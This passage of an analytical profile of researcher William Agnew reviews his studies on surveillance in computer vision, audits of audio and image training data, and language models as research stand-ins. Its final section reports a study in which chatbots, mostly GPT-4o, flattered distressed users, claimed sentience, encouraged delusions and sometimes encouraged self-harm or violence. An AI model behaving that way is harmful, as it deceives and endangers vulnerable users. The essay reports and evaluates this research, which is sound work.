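The last of the four studies was about computer vision, the field behind Agnew's robotics work. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the field's research feeds into surveillance. The other authors were Myra Cheng, Kentrell Owens, Luca Soldaini and Birhane, and all six contributed equally. *Nature* published a revised version in 2025.

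The team collected papers presented at CVPR between 1990 and 2020 and found the patents that cited them. According to Nature Asia (2025), the published study covers more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. The team read 100 of each, chosen at random, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. In the preprint, Kalluri and colleagues define such data to include faces and bodies as well as "human spaces" such as homes, offices and roads, so a program that identifies furniture in a photograph of an office could count. Faces, bodies and other body parts alone accounted for 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents.

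For the full collection, the team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list associated with surveillance. In the preprint, the share of patent-cited papers that had led to such a patent rose from 50% for the 1990s to 79% for the 2010s. This word-list method was much like the one Agnew had helped criticize in the C4 audit. Patents are long, and inventors often list many possible uses, so a single word may be weak evidence of an invention's purpose.

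Companies also never build many of the things they patent, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) cautiously describes most of the patents as ones that "can be used" in surveillance technologies. Kalluri and colleagues replied that they were counting uses described in the documents themselves, so nobody could dismiss the results as unforeseen misuse by others. They also cited research in surveillance studies which holds that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves.

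The first reply holds for the patents, whose inventors did anticipate surveillance, but it does not show that the researchers they cited had the same purpose. The second is a reason to worry about technology before anyone uses it, although few people are likely to fear a patent that never becomes a camera or a program. The study is good evidence that inventors see computer vision as useful for surveillance. To show how much surveillance resulted, researchers would need to connect the patents to products, contracts or police purchases. In a commentary published alongside the *Nature* paper and quoted by Nature Asia, Jathan Sadowski nevertheless agreed that the paper revealed close ties between academic research and surveillance by the military, police and companies.

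The team also criticized the field's language. Vision papers often call people "objects," 404 Media reported in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. The word is a standard technical term for anything a program detects, so its use is weak evidence of an intent to conceal surveillance. But it can still hide surveillance from readers outside the field, who may not realize that an "object tracker" follows people.

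### The dissertation as an account of the change

The introduction to the 2023 dissertation is only three words long, "In this thesis," so Agnew's explanation of how the work fits together appears only in the abstract, the short openings to its parts and a one-paragraph conclusion. The first part contains ARM. The second, on bias, contains the robot and C4 studies. The third, on critical AI research, contains the values and surveillance studies. The fourth presents the Queer in AI case study under the heading "Future Directions."

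In the dissertation's abstract, Agnew starts from the goal of using 3D computer vision for social good. He agrees with critics that many projects with this aim are out of touch with the people they claim to help, or provide ethical cover for surveillance. He argues that researchers therefore need ways to judge a technology's harms and benefits, and that the communities it affects should lead that work. In the openings to the second and third parts, he writes that audits can help predict who a system will harm before it is in wide use, and that critical research lets people in AI check whether their work matches their own values. This reasoning makes ethics part of deciding what to build, and is the closest the dissertation comes to explaining his change of direction.

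Agnew also claims, more specifically, that his ethics research "shaped the technical problems I choose" and led him to new, socially beneficial problems in 3D vision. The dissertation does not support this. ARM, its only technical chapter, dates from 2020, before he had published any of the four studies. The chapter presents the project as a response to robots' failure to handle partly hidden objects and does not mention ethics. The opening to the first part only summarizes ARM and his earlier work on reinforcement learning, and the conclusion names no new problem in 3D vision.

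The dates leave some room for influence. The values team chose its papers when 2019 was the latest year available, so it probably began work by 2020, and Agnew had been organizing Queer in AI since 2018. He may also have had later technical projects in mind that he left out. But the dissertation gives much clearer evidence that his technical work influenced his criticism. His robotics training shows in the robot audit, which used a simulated arm to test a manipulation system, and the surveillance study examined the research field his own robots depended on.

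## Research at Carnegie Mellon since 2023

At Carnegie Mellon, Agnew works in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, which studies how people use computers and how computers affect them. His fellowship comes from the Carnegie Bosch Institute, a partnership between the university and the German engineering company Bosch. He still listed the fellowship as his position in June 2026.

During his first academic year there, he also gave policy advice to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The institute credits him on *Under the radar?*, a report about how people evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

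On his website, Agnew lists grants from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Luminate Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The Ford and MacArthur grants on his CV paid for organizing at Queer in AI and the Resistance AI workshop. He does not say which projects the other two supported.

Since 2023, he has mostly studied the contents of training data, the use of language models in place of human research participants, and the effects of chatbots on people in distress.

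### What is in training data, and who is filtered out

Agnew told Carnegie Mellon University in June 2024 that by understanding a dataset, researchers can understand "what's going to happen in all the downstream models." He was studying music datasets at the time, and the resulting audit also covered speech and other sounds. Agnew was the first of the audit's nine authors. Michael Feffer, Harry Jiang, Ezra Awumey and Sauvik Das were also at Carnegie Mellon, and the others were at Northwestern, Washington and Berkeley.

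Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) began *Sound Check* by identifying the audio datasets researchers use. From about 150 papers posted between May 2023 and May 2024, they collected 175 datasets, more than half of which appeared in only one paper. Audio has few enormous collections like the ones text and image researchers tend to share, where an audit of one collection can be relevant to many models.

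Two authors separately judged whether each dataset was likely to infringe copyright, using its documentation and, where necessary, the recordings. They thought 33% of the music datasets, 20% of the speech datasets and 35% of the sound datasets probably did, about 27% overall. These are informed guesses about the law, and courts are still deciding how it applies to AI training.

The team then inspected nine datasets closely. To choose them, it started with the largest and most used of each type and dropped those that were closed, unsuitable for general training or drawn from the same source as a larger one. The nine included AudioSet, which has two million ten-second clips from YouTube; LibriVox, which has recordings of volunteers reading out-of-copyright books; and Mozilla Common Voice, which has recordings of volunteers reading short sentences.

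In the transcripts of every dataset except Common Voice, "man" was two to ten times as common as "woman." Words about family and childcare appeared more often near "woman," and "power" and "dead" more often near "man." The word "nonbinary" appeared only 24 times. However, "man" can also be an exclamation, and many LibriVox books are over a century old. The counts describe what people talk about, and the team could not measure who was speaking because none of the nine datasets records its speakers' race, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation.

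A toxic-language detector flagged roughly 1% to 3% of the content in each dataset, which adds up to hundreds of hours. Agnew and colleagues argued that even small amounts could matter because language models sometimes repeat text that appears only a few times in their training data. They did not train an audio model to test whether it would do the same.

Three of the authors also listened to samples and found problems that counting words would miss. AudioSet's "funny music" label had been applied to non-Western music. The dataset also included old videos of children talking to the camera, many with fewer than 1,000 views. The people in such videos had some privacy because hardly anyone would come across them, and they lose it when the videos are included in a widely used dataset.

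In the published paper, the team was more cautious than Agnew had been in 2024. He had described preliminary findings that mentions of queer people tended to be more negative, and said that such biases led to uneven performance in finished models. The team wrote that nonbinary people appeared too rarely for it to assess bias against them. Its evidence about finished models came from other researchers. The developers of OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, for example, had blamed its poor results in many languages on training data that was mostly English. This supports a weaker version of Agnew's claim, that a large gap in the data can show where a model is likely to do badly, though finding out how badly still requires testing the model.

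Agnew and colleagues recommended that developers use only recordings whose licenses allow remixing and commercial use, and preferably ask the people recorded for consent. They built a website where people can search several datasets for their own work. Agnew has also worked on tools that help people protect their writing from analysis by language models.

Rachel Hong of the University of Washington, whom Agnew lists among the students he has mentored, led his audits of images. The audits covered DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions released in 2023 for training models such as CLIP. CommonPool's creators distribute a table of captions and web links, and each user downloads the images from the original sites.

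*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), by Hong, Agnew, Tadayoshi Kohno and Jamie Morgenstern, is about a common way of cleaning such collections, in which developers score each image and caption with CLIP and keep the pairs that match best. The team found that this excluded material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. The C4 audit had found a similar problem with a list of banned words, but this filter used a model that was itself trained on web data. The team had to infer which groups the images and captions referred to, and mistakes in doing so could have affected the comparison.

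The next audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), combined a technical study of personal information that the cleaning had missed with an analysis of privacy law. Agnew was the third of six authors, two of whom were at Washington's law school. The team used a random thousandth of CommonPool, or 12.8 million samples. When the team downloaded it in April 2025, 21% of the links no longer worked.

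Software searched the captions and the text inside the images for names, identity numbers and other personal details. It made many errors, such as mistaking random digits for a bank account number, so the researchers counted only flagged images they had checked. They found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses, US Social Security numbers and children's birth certificates. They also found 22 samples that named LGBTQ+ people, eight of them from news sites. Someone who agrees to discuss being gay in a local news article is not also agreeing to appear in a training set.

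The estimate for résumés shows how the team got from a small sample to the whole collection:

1. A search for terms such as "curriculum vitae" produced 3,634 images that could still be downloaded.
2. The researchers removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and images of other things, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168.
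4. Since the sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, 168 résumés imply about 168,000 in total. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 136,000 to 200,000.

Hong and colleagues therefore reported at least 136,000 résumés. The search missed some, including those of people with no public profile. But the figure counts images, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the number of people could be somewhat lower.

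To protect privacy, CommonPool's creators had its download program blur faces unless the user turns this off. To test the blurring, the team ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random images. It flagged 1,445 images in which CommonPool's own detector had found no face. The researchers looked at all of them and confirmed human faces in 854; most of the others were drawings. At that rate, the full collection would have about 109 million images with unblurred faces, with a range of 100 million to 119 million. Most of the confirmed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognize, but some were clear, and some images also showed the person's name.

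Privacy laws differ on whether they protect information that is already on the open web. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does, while California and Oregon exempt some "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to narrow such exemptions. They argue that people publish things for a particular audience, and that information scattered across millions of pages is private in practice until someone collects it.

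People who post résumés may want strangers to see their job titles, but some of the résumés also contained contact details for references or the birth dates of the applicant's children, and those people had not chosen to publish anything. The images were also often on hosting sites where the researchers could not tell who had uploaded them.

The audit makes a strong case that automatic cleaning fails at this scale, but it is less clear how much harm has followed or how much danger any particular person in the dataset faces. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on personal information will not necessarily reveal it. They also could not establish which commercial models, if any, had used CommonPool. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an older dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and other researchers have extracted near-copies of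 training images from Stable Diffusion.

### Language models as research participants

Psychologists, product designers and market researchers depend on people to answer their questions. A language model can answer the same questions within seconds, in the character of a retired nurse in Ohio, for example. Supporters of using models in place of people argue that it makes research cheaper and can supply a wider range of views than researchers usually recruit.

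Agnew lists two papers from 2024 on this idea. He was first author of *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, written with Kevin McKee, Stevie Bergman (with whom he had worked at DeepMind) and others. They reviewed proposals for replacing human participants and found that lower costs and more diverse data were among the main motives. They objected that the proposals conflict with the reasons for involving people, which they described as representation, inclusion and understanding.

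The strength of this objection depends on why researchers need participants. A simulated nurse cannot refuse to take part, complain that the question is the wrong one, or gain any say over the product. Giving people that say is a major purpose of participatory design, which Queer in AI advocates, so a model would be a poor substitute even if it predicted their answers perfectly. The objection matters much less when a researcher only wants to find confusing survey questions before real people take the survey. It also leaves open how accurate the simulated answers are, which researchers can find out only by comparing them with real ones.

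Shivani Kapania led the second paper, *Simulacrum of Stories*. Agnew was the second of five authors, with Motahhare Eslami, Hoda Heidari and Sarah Fox of Carnegie Mellon. The team interviewed 19 qualitative researchers, who study people mainly through conversation and observation, and had them question a language model as if it were a study participant.

The researchers were skeptical at first and were surprised that the model's stories resembled those they had heard from people. As they asked more questions, they found that its answers gave little detail or context. They also worried that the model was being used to represent people who had not consented, and that synthetic interviews could discredit their field.

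These judges know what a good interview sounds like, but they also have a professional stake in the answer, and they knew they were talking to a model, which may have made them harsher. A blind comparison of real and synthetic transcripts would be a better test of quality. Later models may give richer answers than those of 2024, but the concern about consent would remain because the community being imitated would still not have given permission.

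### Chatbots and people in distress

Agnew has worked on mental health with Jared Moore of Stanford. In 2025 they and others tested language models against standards for therapists. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and sometimes responded inappropriately, for example by encouraging delusions. The paper also cites a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a purpose-built chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. A specialized program can help some patients even if a general chatbot, used without supervision, harms others.

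The 2026 study examined those harms in real conversations. A "delusional spiral" is a long series of exchanges in which a user develops false beliefs, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Agnew was one of 14 authors and one of three credited with the investigation. He also worked on the methods, validation, funding and first draft. The team included Myra Cheng, a co-author of the surveillance study, and Nick Haber, both at Stanford, as well as a psychiatrist.

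Chat logs are private, and the companies that hold them rarely share them with outsiders, so the team asked users for theirs. From September 2025 to January 2026, it ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and invited them to upload their logs. The Human Line Project, a support organization for such people, provided other logs after removing identifying details. Journalists who had reported on some of the cases also referred participants.

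The researchers excluded eight logs that were not in English, some that were hard to process, and any that showed no sign of delusions. This left 19 people and 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half of the logs involved far-fetched scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant first used the chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

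Moore and colleagues defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash label every message. Labeling messages is a more limited role for a language model than standing in for people, and the team could check the labels. On 560 messages that people had also labeled, the model matched the majority 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with people was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the people themselves.

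Agreement between the model and people varied widely around this average. It was only 0.08 for messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, so the counts for that category mean little. The counts for suicidal and violent thoughts, the most serious categories, are more reliable because two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

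In the study, 15.5% of users' messages were labeled as showing delusional thinking, and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as claiming or implying sentience. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. They did worse with violent thoughts, which they discouraged in only 17% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. They also report in one place that 15 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that all 19 did. Even the lower figures indicate serious failures, but these inconsistencies make the exact percentages unreliable.

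The study cannot show how common such spirals are. Its participants volunteered because they or their families believed that a chatbot had done harm, and the team kept only the 19 logs that contained delusions. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a representative sample of all users. The team asked AI companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases. These would help researchers understand the problem, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of users.

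The lack of ordinary conversations for comparison also makes it hard to identify causes. The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages, but they may do this nearly as often with people who never become deluded. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may talk longer and express more affection. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations.

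They nevertheless recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic or platonic attachment to users. This is a reasonable precaution against claims of sentience, which played a part in many of the delusions and which few users need for ordinary tasks. The case for stopping all expressions of friendship is weaker, since many people seem to enjoy them without harm and the study did not include those people. OpenAI, whose models feature in most of the conversations, helped fund the research with a gift and free use of its models.

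### Recent directions and 3D vision

Agnew has also begun to study how AI affects work. In a December post on Bluesky, Agnew (2025) asked visual artists to take a survey about generative AI in the workplace and its effect on creative careers. The project continues the audio audit's concern with artists' rights, this time through artists' own accounts of their experiences.

3D vision, by contrast, has almost disappeared from his published work. The most recent paper about it on his curriculum vitae is ARM, from 2020. None of the seven papers listed from 2024 and 2025 is about 3D vision, and neither is the CommonPool privacy audit or the study of delusional spirals. The DataComp audits involved computer vision, but they examined how 2D images from the web were collected and filtered.
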